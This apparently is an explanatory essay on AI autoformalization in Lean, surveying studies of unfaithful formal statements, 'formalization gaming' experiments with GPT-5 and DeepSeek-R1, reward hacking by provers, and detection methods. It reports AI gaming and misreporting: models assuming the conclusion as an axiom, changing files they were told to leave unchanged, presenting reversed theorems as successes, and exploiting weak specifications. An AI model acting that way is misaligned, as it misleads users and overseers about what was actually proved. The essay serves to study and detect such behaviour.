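Developers often train provers by *expert iteration*, in which the model produces proofs, Lean checks them, and the model trains on the accepted ones before the next round. If the model also writes the statements, each round filters them in the same way. In the simplest version, where the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix of statements it trained on and *f* and *u* stay constant, each round multiplies the ratio of faithful to unfaithful statements by *f*/*u*. The ratios in the two invented cases therefore diverge quickly.

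| Rounds of training | Faithful share, hard problem | Faithful share, textbook problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 97% |

Actual training would be slower and less regular. A model doesn't copy its data perfectly, and most training sets mix easy and hard problems. Easy problems supply most of the successful examples, so the good habits a model learns from them might carry over to the hard ones.

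Some methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its high-scoring outputs more likely, weaken this protection. Yu and colleagues use one such method for part of their training. It scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, so a single success among many failures gets a high score. If the reward depended on proof, training would strongly reinforce a lone success on the invented hard problem, even though that success is more likely than not to be unfaithful.

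### Rewards for well-formed statements

Several experiments that seem to show this drift trained formalizers with a reward for any statement that Lean accepted as well formed, which requires no proof. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* (Sorg, 2025) reports that this reward alone led to valid but meaningless Lean statements.

In one *FormaRL* experiment, the researchers removed the meaning check from the reward, and the formalizer learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. Given a problem about functions of complex numbers, it wrote a theorem with a relevant-sounding name, no hypotheses and the conclusion `False`. On a test set of undergraduate mathematics, all of its statements were well formed and none matched the problem. When the researchers instead removed the check for well-formedness, the model copied the English text into its answer.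 The judge accepted about 75 percent of these outputs as consistent with the problem, but Lean accepted fewer than 1 percent.

A theorem that concludes `False` from no hypotheses is impossible to prove, so it would have received no reward for proofs. The easiest statement to write is not the easiest to prove. These results are good evidence that a formalizer will neglect meaning if its reward doesn't depend on it. They don't show that rewarding proofs leads a formalizer to choose statements that are easy to prove, although a model that learned to write `True` instead of `False` would satisfy both rewards.

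The usual remedy is to reward meaning as well. Sorg combined the well-formedness check with a measure of meaning, either a formal comparison with a reference translation or a numerical similarity score that doesn't need a reference. The best model wrote well-formed statements 26 percent of the time on a single attempt, up from 17 percent, but its gains on the comparison with reference translations were modest. Chen and colleagues give the main reward only if a statement is well formed and a language model judges it consistent with the problem. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026) translates the formal statement back into English and rewards similarity to the original.

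Measures of meaning can also reward easy statements. One of the comparisons Sorg considered is BEq+, which treats two formal statements as equivalent if a limited set of automatic proof steps can derive each from the other. Min and colleagues point out that this can fail when both statements are easy to prove. For example, BEq+ can match *n* × 1 = *n* with *n* + 0 = *n*, because the automatic steps can prove each one without using the other. Such mistakes seem rare, since 98 percent of the matches are correct according to figures Min and colleagues cite. But when the reference statement is easy to prove, a formalizer could earn the reward with an unrelated easy statement.

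### Rewards for proofs

Mathesis, the system that Yu and colleagues built at Huawei, is a closer test because its formalizer does learn from proofs. In the first stage of training, a statement earns one point if it is well formed and another if a language model judges that it matches the problem. In the second, the formalizer writes several statements for each problem, and those that pass both checks go to a prover. The formalizer then trains on pairs of statements, learning to prefer one that the prover proved over one that it didn't. Proof success therefore helps train the formalizer instead of only filtering its statements, though the check on meaning comes first.

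After the second stage, the success rate of the system's provers rose by an average of 13 percent on Gaokao-Formal, a set of 495 problems from China's college entrance exams, and by 2 percent on the easier MiniF2F set. Weakened statements could produce the same improvement, so Yu and colleagues tested for them.

Lean experts compared statements from before and after the second stage without knowing which were which, with instructions to mark any weakened statement as incorrect. The sample had 50 problems each from Gaokao-Formal and MiniF2F, all of which had passed an automated check of meaning. The share of correct statements rose from 70 to 78 percent on Gaokao-Formal and from 90 to 92 percent on MiniF2F. The proofs also became slightly longer, from an average of 31.3 to 33.4 steps on Gaokao-Formal, whereas one would expect shorter proofs if the theorems had become trivial.

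The examples suggest that the formalizer instead learned to write faithful statements that are easier to prove. In one problem, a factory makes a product at a constant rate, and the task is to prove a formula for its total profit. Before the second stage, the formalizer expressed the profit as an integral, and the prover failed on all 32 attempts. Afterwards, the formalizer used plain algebra, and the prover succeeded on 28 of 32. Yu and colleagues judged both versions faithful. A formalizer that learns to write the easier of several faithful statements raises *f*, which makes the certificates more trustworthy.

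Mathesis is therefore good evidence that learning from proofs doesn't always lead to convenient formalizations, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. With only 50 statements in each group, chance could easily account for a difference of four. The proof lengths cover only problems that the prover solved, and that set of problems may have changed between the two measurements. The experts judged statements that had passed the meaning check, whether or not the prover had proved them, so their figures don't measure what share of the certificates are faithful. School problems are also closer to the textbook case than to the hard one, and the formula predicts that selection helps with such problems.

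A second example involves the prover's answer rather than the wording of the statement. In the earlier problem of finding all real *x* such that *x*² = 4, a prover rewarded for a proof can earn the reward by restating the condition as its answer, without solving the problem. Lin and colleagues say that this shortcut causes reward hacking when provers train by reinforcement learning, and that blocking it normally requires a reference answer.

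Their own prover works without a reference answer by restricting what it can propose. It receives a list of possible answers from another model and may add new ones only if everything on the list is a whole number or a finite decimal. A restated condition is neither, so the prover can't submit it. In tests where the correct answer was never on the list, letting the prover add answers raised the share of statements with an accepted proof from 6.6 to 22.3 percent.

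The restriction doesn't help with the faulty candy problem, because 6 and 12 are both whole numbers and Lean accepts both. Lin and colleagues train their prover to expose such faults by giving one point for a proof that works for one answer and two points for a proof that works for two or more different answers.

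## Deliberate gaming and the experiment that looked for it

Selection can fill a collection of certificates with easy statements even if every translation was an honest attempt. A model could also do this deliberately, by writing a statement it can prove when it recognizes that it can't prove a faithful one. Kim and colleagues looked for this behavior in two 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They found no systematic gaming when one model wrote the statement and proof together. When they split the work into two stages, GPT-5 often declared the conclusion it was supposed to prove as an axiom. The difference probably has less to do with the model's honesty than with what each set-up allowed it to do when it had no proof.

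### Mistakes, opportunism and deception

Suppose a model drops the 4 from the candy problem and proves that 6 divides 12. Lean accepts the proof regardless of why the model dropped the 4.

The model may simply be mistaken. Nothing in its processing represents the difference between the statement and the question, and it would have left out the 4 even if nobody had asked for a proof. Such mistakes include ordinary slips and weak statements that a model writes out of habit after training on statements that had been proved.

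An opportunistic model registers that a formal statement leaves something out, but uses the statement because it can prove it. The model could still disclose this in a comment explaining that it proved only a weaker claim, and a user who read the comment would not be misled.

A deceptive model chooses the weak statement and also presents it so that the reader will believe it answers the question. It might give the theorem a reassuring name or describe it in English as if the 4 were still there.

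These possibilities call for different remedies. Better translation reduces mistakes, and an opportunistic model may stop choosing easier statements if it can report failure without penalty. A deceptive model would favor changes that reviewers tend to miss, so reviewers could find few errors either because the model behaves well or because it hides its changes well.

Behavior alone often can't show which of the three is happening. If unfaithful statements become more common when a proof is required, that suggests opportunism, but a habit from training could produce the same pattern.

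### Defining gaming by its result

Kim and colleagues define formalization gaming as a proof succeeding because the statement was unfaithful, whether or not the prover intended it. An observer can apply this definition with only the puzzle, the Lean file and the correct answer.

Judging intent would require access to the model's reasoning. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) note in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* that closed models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini show outside users at most a summary of their reasoning. Even a full reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer, can mislead. Amonkar and colleagues cite earlier findings that models omit hints that influenced their answers and construct justifications afterwards.

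Kim and colleagues look for one indirect sign of deliberate gaming. They draw on Thilo Hagendorff's work on deception in language models, in which a false output counts as deception rather than hallucination only if it is part of a systematic pattern. They apply a similar standard to distinguish gaming from limited ability.

The definition counts some innocent errors as gaming. For example, a careless formalizer might list the conclusion among the hypotheses, which would count as gaming whenever the prover couldn't have proved the faithful version. The definition also leaves out some deliberate acts because they don't change whether a proof succeeds. A model might assume the conclusion to save effort on a theorem it could have proved honestly, or it might try to force a proof that Lean rejects.

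It can also be hard to know whether a faithful statement would have had a proof. For a logic puzzle, the official answer usually settles this. If the answer is "uncertain", the premises support neither the conclusion nor its negation, so a proof of either one points to an unfaithful file or a faulty puzzle. The definition of gaming is therefore easiest to apply to puzzles with official answers, where convenient formalizations do the least harm. For an open problem in mathematics, nobody knows whether the faithful statement has a proof, and what counts as gaming may depend on how long the prover would have searched.

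### How the experiment worked

Kim and colleagues used 303 puzzles from two existing collections. The 203 from FOLIO each give premises and a conclusion, which is true in 72 cases, false in 62 and uncertain in 69. The 100 from Multi-LogiEval are yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The answer is yes for 60 and no for 40, but the models could decline to give either.

Each model tried every puzzle three times under each set of instructions. If its Lean code didn't compile, it could revise it.

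| Condition | Task | How the model could decline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Translate the puzzle and prove the conclusion or its negation | Answer "Uncertain" |
| Directed | Translate the puzzle and prove the answer that the instructions name | Answer "Failure" |
| Nudged | The same as directed, with a hint that the problem is subtle | Answer "Failure" |
| Two-stage, step 1 | Translate the premises and conclusion without proving anything | Not needed |
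| Two-stage, step 2 | Supply a proof without changing the axioms or the theorem | Answer "Uncertain" |

The nudged condition included a hint that "a straightforward literal translation of the premises may not be sufficient" to prove the conclusion, which comes close to inviting the model to alter the premises.

In the directed and nudged conditions, each model received every puzzle twice, once with a request to prove the conclusion and once with a request to prove its negation. This allows a check similar to the one that exposed the faulty candy statement. Consistent premises can't imply both a conclusion and its negation, so if a model proves both, at least one file is unfaithful or the question has more than one reading.

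Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 judged faithfulness by comparing the axioms in a file with the premises of the puzzle, and it classified any errors.

### When the models could decline

At baseline, the models' definite answers were correct 94 to 98 percent of the time. When the instructions named a wrong answer, the models tended to report failure instead of forcing a proof. Kim and colleagues checked how many of the wrong answers came from unfaithful files.

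| Condition | Wrong answers with a faithful file | Wrong answers with an unfaithful file | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31 | 4 | 11.4% |
| Directed | 32 | 8 | 20.0% |
| Nudged | 32 | 17 | 34.7% |

A faithful translation can lead to a wrong answer if the puzzle is faulty. Kim and colleagues found eight puzzles with errors. In four of them, the premises include both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, so a prover can prove anything from a faithful translation.

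Unfaithful errors made up 34.7 percent of errors with the nudge (17 cases) and 16.0 percent in the other two conditions combined (12 cases). The fairest comparison is between the nudged and directed conditions, which differ only in the hint. There were 8 unfaithful errors in the directed condition and 17 in the nudged one, while each had 32 faithful errors. If the hint had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 17 would occur about one time in nine. Even this estimate assumes the errors are independent, although one puzzle can produce several. The hint probably did some harm, but the evidence is weak.

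The 69 uncertain puzzles are the most direct test, since no faithful file can prove either answer. The judge found 1 unfaithful error on these puzzles at baseline, 6 in the directed condition and 11 in the nudged condition. With two models and two directions, a single run of the nudged condition gave 276 opportunities to force a proof, so 11 errors is a rate of about 4 percent, or less if the count covers all three runs. That is low, given how strongly the instructions encouraged the models to depart from the premises.

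Few of the unfaithful errors were blatant. Of the 29 across all three conditions, 11 added common knowledge that wasn't in the premises, and 2 assumed the conclusion. People often add common knowledge when they read such puzzles. In one puzzle, the premises put Beijing in northern China and the conclusion puts it in southern China. The official answer is "uncertain", but Kim and colleagues think it should be "false". Unless the premises include the fact that no city is in both regions, a Lean proof needs it as an extra axiom, which would count as fabricated under the judge's instructions.

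After Kim and colleagues removed the faulty puzzles, the two-direction check found 32 cases in which a model supported both answers to the same puzzle under the same kind of instructions. This could have happened in about 1,200 combinations of model, puzzle and instructions. Only 4 of the 32 cases involved FOLIO puzzles, all with GPT-5 under the nudge.

These 32 cases contain 56 proofs offered for a wrong answer:

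- Kim and colleagues classified 23 as unfaithful, 19 of them from the nudged condition.
- Another 12 came from ambiguous questions, such as the one about Alex's sunburn.
- In the remaining 21, the theorem stated the opposite of what the model was supposed to prove. The instructions asked for a proof of "yes", and the model proved "no" and presented it as a success.

Kim and colleagues treat the 21 reversed theorems as artifacts of the Multi-LogiEval questions, and a simple rule can detect them. But reversing the conclusion allows a proof where a faithful statement would have none, so their own definition of gaming could arguably cover these theorems too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 20 of the 21. The reversals are more likely to come from confusion about the direction of the question than from a plan, since a reader could spot them immediately.

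### When the instructions demanded a proof

In the two-stage pipeline, the model first writes a Lean file with the axioms, the theorem and `sorry` in place of a proof. It is then given the file and told to supply the proof and leave the rest unchanged, but nothing else prevents it from altering the statement. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-5 fabricated 107 axioms in the second step, and they classified 105 of its modifications.

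| What GPT-5 did to the file | Cases |
|---|---|
| Assumed the conclusion as an axiom | 59 |
| Added common knowledge that the premises don't state | 17 |
| Invented a fact | 13 |
| Introduced a contradiction | 12 |
| Got a negation or a quantifier wrong | 2 |
| Made a faithful change | 2 |

This looks like the most blatant gaming in the study, but the instructions often left GPT-5 no honest way to complete the file. The theorem from the first step always stated the puzzle's conclusion, whatever the right answer was. In 171 of the 303 puzzles the right answer was "false", "no" or "uncertain", so a faithful version of that theorem could not be proved unless the puzzle itself was faulty.

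The model could still give the right answer in words, but the instructions also required complete code with a valid proof, and their only example showed a successful proof. On those 171 puzzles, a model could supply a proof only by changing the file. The instructions for the unified conditions, by contrast, included an example of a model reporting that it had failed to find a proof. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage design may itself have induced unfaithfulness, since the second step had to compensate for a translation written without regard to the answer.

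GPT-5's answer after assuming the conclusion matters for judging its intent. If it answered "true", it was presenting an empty proof as evidence, but if it answered "uncertain", it had filled a gap in the code without claiming that the gap was closed.

DeepSeek-R1 tended to make its errors earlier, mistranslating premises in the first step and then proving the resulting theorem without changing the file. Kim and colleagues detected GPT-5's additions by comparing the files from the two steps, but this comparison can't reveal an error that was already in the first file.

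### Case 177: medals in Tokyo

One FOLIO puzzle shows both behaviors. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion states that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. The official answer is "true". A reader connects the two by assuming that the last summer games were the ones in Tokyo. A Lean file that represents the place and the event separately needs a rule to connect them.

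GPT-5 used one predicate for winning the most medals in a location and another for winning the most at an event. Kim and colleagues count its translation of the premise as faithful. In the second step, GPT-5 had no rule connecting the two predicates, and it added the conclusion as an axiom instead of adding such a rule. It then answered "uncertain", although the file contained a formal proof of the conclusion. GPT-5 didn't use that proof to support its answer, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to mislead.

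DeepSeek-R1 used a single predicate and translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals in the last Olympics". This made the premise identical to the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered "true". Neither the comparison between steps nor the judge detected the altered premise. In its reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 had noted that this reading "would make the theorem trivial" before adopting it.

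This is the closest the study comes to direct evidence of opportunism. The trace shows that DeepSeek-R1 recognized how the reading would affect the theorem, but not that it chose the reading for that reason. Its instructions for this step were to translate without proving anything, so an easy theorem brought no immediate benefit. "In Tokyo" may also be shorthand for the Tokyo games, in which case the translation just makes the reference explicit. A better test would keep the wording of the premise and vary whether merging the two phrases helps the proof. If DeepSeek-R1 merged them only when doing so helped the proof, the case for opportunism would be much stronger.

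Case 177 also shows a problem with defining gaming by its result, because whether it counts as gaming depends on which faithful file we compare it with. If the faithful file included the connecting rule, it would also have had a proof, so DeepSeek-R1's translation didn't change the result. Without the rule, the faithful file would have had no proof, and the translation did change the result.

### What the judge missed

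In case 41, the judge missed that a file had replaced one predicate with another. The cat example shows how such a replacement can help a proof. If "the cat is blue" were written in the file as "the cat is nice", the conclusion would follow at once. The file would still have the same number of axioms and no contradiction, and each axiom would still seem to correspond to a premise.

Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 6 errors that it had missed. They also found false alarms, in which the judge flagged logically equivalent rewordings. The sample mixed wrong answers with other kinds of cases, so it supports only a rough estimate. If the judge also missed errors in 12 percent of the 95 wrong answers whose files it passed as faithful, about 11 more files were unfaithful. That would raise the total from 29 to about 40, still a minority of the 124 wrong answers.

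Unfaithful files that lead to correct answers are a larger blind spot, because they raise a model's precision, as DeepSeek-R1's did in case 177. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers may hide other unfaithful formalizations. The high precision at baseline is therefore good evidence that the models seldom forced wrong answers, but much weaker evidence that their files were faithful.

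### Little pressure to cheat

The unified conditions made honesty easy because the puzzles were short and the model could report failure without penalty. A model that can see that the premises don't settle the question has little reason to look for a statement that is easier to prove. A prover working on an open problem, however, may be unable to tell whether the faithful statement is false or just hard to prove. If it is also being trained with a reward only for proofs, it gains nothing by reporting failure.

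Kim and colleagues gave the models instructions but did not train them on a reward for completed proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained with a similar reward to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model earned the reward when the verifier accepted its program. Some specifications were so weak that a program could pass by always returning the same constant. One, for example, required only that the program return a non-negative number. In other tasks, the prompt contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model learned to call it.

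The Dafny model learned to exploit weak formal statements when it came across them, but it was not gaming the formalization, because it didn't write the specifications. A model that also wrote the statements could learn to write weak ones. Training can also teach a prover to get around the proof check. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) identifies nine ways a prover passed Lean's check with a fake proof, and compares the original problem with the submitted file to catch them.

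The two-stage results are limited for a different reason. The same model wrote and proved each statement, and it could have ignored the instruction not to change the file. The results therefore don't show what would happen if an independent formalizer wrote the statements or if a program blocked changes to the file.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, but several test parts of it.

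The closest experiment tests whether formalizers preserve errors. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model introduce an error into each. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if a prover can prove the translation, the formalizer has almost certainly changed the meaning. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction.

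In one example, a false step involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. Kimina, a model trained to formalize mathematics, declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the statement was vacuous and therefore provable. When Kimina received the original, correct step, it correctly declared *x* to be a real number. Case 177 lacks this kind of paired comparison, although a single pair could be a coincidence.

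All four specialized formalizers in the study often made false steps provable. The general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so significantly less. Among the specialized formalizers, Goedel was the best at translating correct steps, but it was also the most prone to silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues consider this a likely side effect of training formalizers to produce correct Lean statements. Size could also partly explain the difference, since the general-purpose models are much larger.

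The models in *FaithformBench* only had to write the statement, so the study doesn't test unified generation. But its results fit with Kim and colleagues' finding that general-purpose models can often leave an unprovable claim unprovable. They also suggest that a formalizer can become biased toward provable statements without any visible aim to mislead.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in a tool that checks university students' proofs. The tool translates each step into Lean and has to preserve the student's mistakes to point them out. It unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (less than 2 percent) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19 percent). When the tool revised its Lean code in response to compiler errors, it sometimes repaired the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve it. Revising code until Lean accepts it could produce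 this result even if the model never detected that it was changing the student's argument.

Lin and colleagues tried something loosely similar to the directed condition. They gave openly available formalizers either the correct or an incorrect answer to include in the statement. A formalizer that distorts statements to make the given answer provable should produce more faulty statements when that answer is incorrect. They found no clear difference, although their two-answer test can miss faults.

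Amonkar and colleagues looked at what newer open models write before they formalize. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B problems in scheduling, planning and logic, and asked each model to write a program that would find the answer, without solving the problem in its reasoning. But the models worked out a complete answer in 77 percent of 2,000 traces.

Most of the programs then computed the answer independently. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 took at least part of it from the trace, including 47 that printed an answer they had not computed. Printing the answer resembles assuming the conclusion in Lean, and checking the output doesn't catch it. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer from the trace passed.

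Instructions affected these shortcuts unevenly. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 answer-printing programs on a single task, planning a series of meetings in Python. Two differently worded warnings reduced that number to 0 and 1. Programs that computed the answer but relied on some decisions from the trace went from 11 to 15 with one warning and to 7 with the other. Counting only the answer-printing programs would therefore overstate the warnings' effect.

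In 84 cases, the trace had reached a wrong answer and the program appeared to compute its own answer, yet 37 of those programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The model may have misread the problem before writing either the trace or the program, or the trace's answer may have influenced the program in ways the judge couldn't detect.

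## How often AI-written statements are unfaithful and how this is detected

Published estimates of how often AI systems write unfaithful statements range from under 2 percent to over 40 percent. They vary partly because newer models translate better than older ones and some areas of mathematics are harder to translate. The rest of the variation comes from the detection methods. All of them miss some errors, and some also flag correct statements. A person or a language model can compare a statement with the question, or a prover can test the statement, for example by trying to prove a version that should be false. None of the estimates shows by itself that a system favored statements that were easy to prove.

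### A human baseline

People make these mistakes too. The ProofNet benchmark pairs each of 371 undergraduate exercises with a formal statement in an older version of Lean. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined two copies that others had converted to the current version, Lean 4, and found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8 percent. The conversions had changed very little, so many of the mistakes probably date from the original.

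Researchers had used these statements as an answer key, so a formalizer could lose credit for a correct translation that differed from a faulty reference. Poiroux and colleagues released a corrected version, and the figure describes the benchmark as it stood in 2024.

### Asking language models to judge

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems formalize, but not prove, 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a formalization if it compiled, meaning that it was well formed in Lean, and if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The best of the eight systems in their main comparison was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and revise its work after an error message. Its formalizations compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2 percent), and both models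 accepted 131 of those (57.7 percent of the 227).

A human expert read 70 of the accepted statements and found 67 faithful. Three other human reviewers read all 67 rejected statements and, by majority vote, judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. If the accepted sample is typical, about 30 percent of the agent's compiling statements were unfaithful, slightly less than the 34 percent that the judges rejected. The 30 percent estimate is close to the ProofNet figure, although the problems and standards differ.

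The same three reviewers also graded Aristotle's translations of 60 randomly chosen statements from the set. One output was missing, and the automatic verdict matched the reviewers' majority verdict in 54 of the other 59 cases.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. On the Aristotle sample, pairs of reviewers agreed in 76 to 91 percent of cases. They gave one of the agent's translations scores of 10, 5 and 2, while Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The textbook theorem is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, and the agent translated this almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The translated theorem is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the hypotheses but does not contain the identity.

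Adding Gemini as a second judge made little difference. Across all the systems, it accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Zhang and colleagues caution that different language models tend to make the same errors, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. Without tools, each model wrote more compiling statements than the agent had, and the judge accepted 83 percent of the 227 statements for each. GPT-5.2 had reached only 21 percent without tools.

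The judge rejected 54 of the compiling statements from the two newer models. Opus 5.5 and another recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then reviewed those rejections with access to Lean and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge or to textbook statements that were false or ambiguous as written. Lean proofs support part of this conclusion by showing that nine pairs of statements were equivalent even though the judge had graded the two statements in each pair differently.

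The count of four errors is a minimum, because nobody checked the accepted statements and the same review missed about one error in six on statements that people had labeled. Opus 5.5 was also reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the difference from the agent's results is large.

A judge's rejections also become less reliable as formalizers improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if 30 percent of a system's statements are unfaithful, 79 percent of the judge's rejections will be correct. If 1 percent are unfaithful, only 8 percent of the rejections will be correct, and counting every rejection as an error would overstate the share of unfaithful statements about tenfold.

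### Turning the prover on the statement

Contradictory hypotheses are easy to test for by replacing the conclusion with `False` and giving the result to a prover. If the prover finds a proof, nothing can satisfy the hypotheses and the original theorem is vacuous. This test would expose the earlier theorem about a prime number equal to 4. It would also raise a false alarm for a theorem meant to show that something is impossible, since its hypotheses are supposed to contradict each other.

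The test misses contradictions that the prover can't find. It also misses hypotheses that are consistent but assume too much, such as the two unproved properties in the file that Aristotle wrote for Grechuk. Nor does it catch empty statements that have no hypotheses.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that is essentially this theorem. Let *n* be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let *r* be 1/(*n* + 1). Then (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. No such *n* exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

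Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether the number in a definition like this one exists, and they conclude that no AI formalizer can always preserve meaning. The result concerns the worst case, so it gives little evidence about how often formalizers mistranslate ordinary mathematics. A formalizer can also avoid this problem by making the existence of *n* part of the claim. If *n* doesn't exist, the claim is then false and no prover can prove it.

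Another test is to alter a claim before a model formalizes it, as Cornish and colleagues did when they had models formalize steps with deliberate errors. If the resulting formal statement can be proved, the model mistranslated the claim, provided that the altered claim really is false.

Testing a formalizer by changing the question misses some of the errors that matter most here. Suppose a formalizer restricts Goldbach's conjecture to even numbers from 4 to 1,000. A tester might change "even" to "odd", and the formalizer might apply the same restriction when it translates the altered question. The altered claim is still false within that range, because 11 is not the sum of two primes, so the prover correctly fails to prove it and the restriction goes unnoticed. The test also examines a translation of the altered question, so it is better evidence about a formalizer's habits than about any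 one statement it wrote.

The two-answer test, which exposed the faulty candy problem, applies the same idea to the answer. Lin and colleagues used it on 626 competition problems that each have exactly one answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the formalizer, two different answers were provable for 11 problems, or 1.8 percent. The main test flagged 5.4 percent of statements from three open-weight formalizers, which anyone can download and run, and further runs raised this to 6.1 percent.

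These rates are lower bounds, because a prover may fail to find the second proof, and some faulty statements allow only one answer, which can be the wrong one. Accepted answers may still be wrong less often than these rates suggest. When Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol's statements to choose among proposed answers, 0.7 to 1.2 percent of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong.

The flagged statements also provide a rare check on judges, because each one is known to be unfaithful without anyone having to read it. Their errors make wrong answers provable, and those are the errors a judge most needs to catch. Lin and colleagues gave 225 of these statements to two recent models without mentioning the double proofs. Gemini 3.7 Flash labeled 37 of them faithful (16 percent), and GPT-6 Astra labeled 17 faithful (8 percent), all of which were among Gemini's 37. Using both models would have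 caught only one more statement than GPT-6 Astra alone, and GPT-6 Astra had marked that one as uncertain.

### Proving two versions equivalent

If a prover can derive each of two formal statements from the other, they have the same mathematical content, even if they look quite different. Someone who has a statement of a question that is known to be faithful can therefore use it to check other statements of the same question.

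Zhang and colleagues took 40 of the agent's statements that the expert had confirmed and compared them with accepted statements that other versions of the agent had written for the same problems. Their procedure, BEq, required each proof to use the other statement, so that two unrelated but easy theorems wouldn't count as equivalent. It proved 113 of 183 pairs equivalent. In 67 of those, the two statements were written in noticeably different ways.

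The other 70 pairs remain unresolved because the search may have been too weak to find the proofs, a common limitation. Poiroux and colleagues' BEq+ test, for example, recognized only 48.3 percent of the pairs that people had labeled as equivalent, so a failed comparison is weak evidence of an error.

Unless one of two formal statements has been confirmed as faithful, proving them equivalent shows only that the two formalizers agree. If both omit the same condition, the prover will still prove the statements equivalent and the error will remain. This seems a particular risk when readers also overlook the condition, or when the formalizers were trained on the same data.

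### Whole textbooks

AI agents now formalize entire textbooks, and their developers often report success as the share of the code that compiles without gaps. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) audited the meaning of the statements in three such projects. RepoProver covers a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, and M2F covers hundreds of pages of analysis. OpenMath is the same team's formalization of a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers.

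The audit used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to check whether each formal statement implies its informal source and vice versa. The audit generally counted a formal statement as different from its source if it didn't imply the source.

| Project | Statements judged different |
|---|---|
| RepoProver | 18% |
| M2F | 25% |
| OpenMath | 42% |

OpenMath has the highest rate even though its code contains no unfinished proofs or added axioms. Meek and colleagues think Mathlib's coverage explains much of the difference between the projects.

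Some of the figures are more reliable than others. For nearly all of M2F, the judge compared the Lean code with descriptions that M2F itself had generated, so it would miss an error that appeared in both. People checked only 20 of the verdicts, all from OpenMath, and agreed with 18. The other two were false alarms, and Meek and colleagues expect the audit to slightly overstate the number of errors.

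The errors that people confirmed in OpenMath are the kinds that make a theorem easier to prove. One textbook theorem covers a type of matrix of any size, but its Lean version is seven separate theorems, for sizes 1 to 7. The Lean version of another theorem adds a hypothesis that limits the size of a matrix, and that of a third adds a hypothesis that a matrix has an inverse. The Lean version of a definition that introduces three quantities defines only one.

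OpenMath's rules may have encouraged this. The agent could save its work only if the code compiled, and the system normally prevented the number of unfinished proofs from rising. An agent that couldn't prove a theorem in full could satisfy both rules by adding a hypothesis or restricting the range. This is a guess, because Meek and colleagues don't report what the agent tried before it settled on sizes 1 to 7.

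AI models also did most of the checking of meaning in a larger project. Bastounis and colleagues recount Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. According to Meta's paper, the project had formalized 56 percent of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, replied that he "could not find a single one" without a fatal error. This is one reader's assessment of one book, but it suggests that AI judges can fail badly even when developers set them up to check for faithfulness.

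### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The textbook projects formalized known mathematics, but in September 2026 Lean was used in a claim about one of the best-known open problems, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, with a written proof and a Lean formalization. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and the Lean formalization took another 17 hours.

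The formal theorem needs careful reading. OpenAI's repository for the Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes two results, one for unbounded space and one for a periodic setting. In each, for some smooth starting conditions and some smooth outside force, no suitable smooth solution lasts forever. The repository matches them to two of the alternatives in the problem's formulation. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that most people who mention the problem mean the version without an outside force, and that OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

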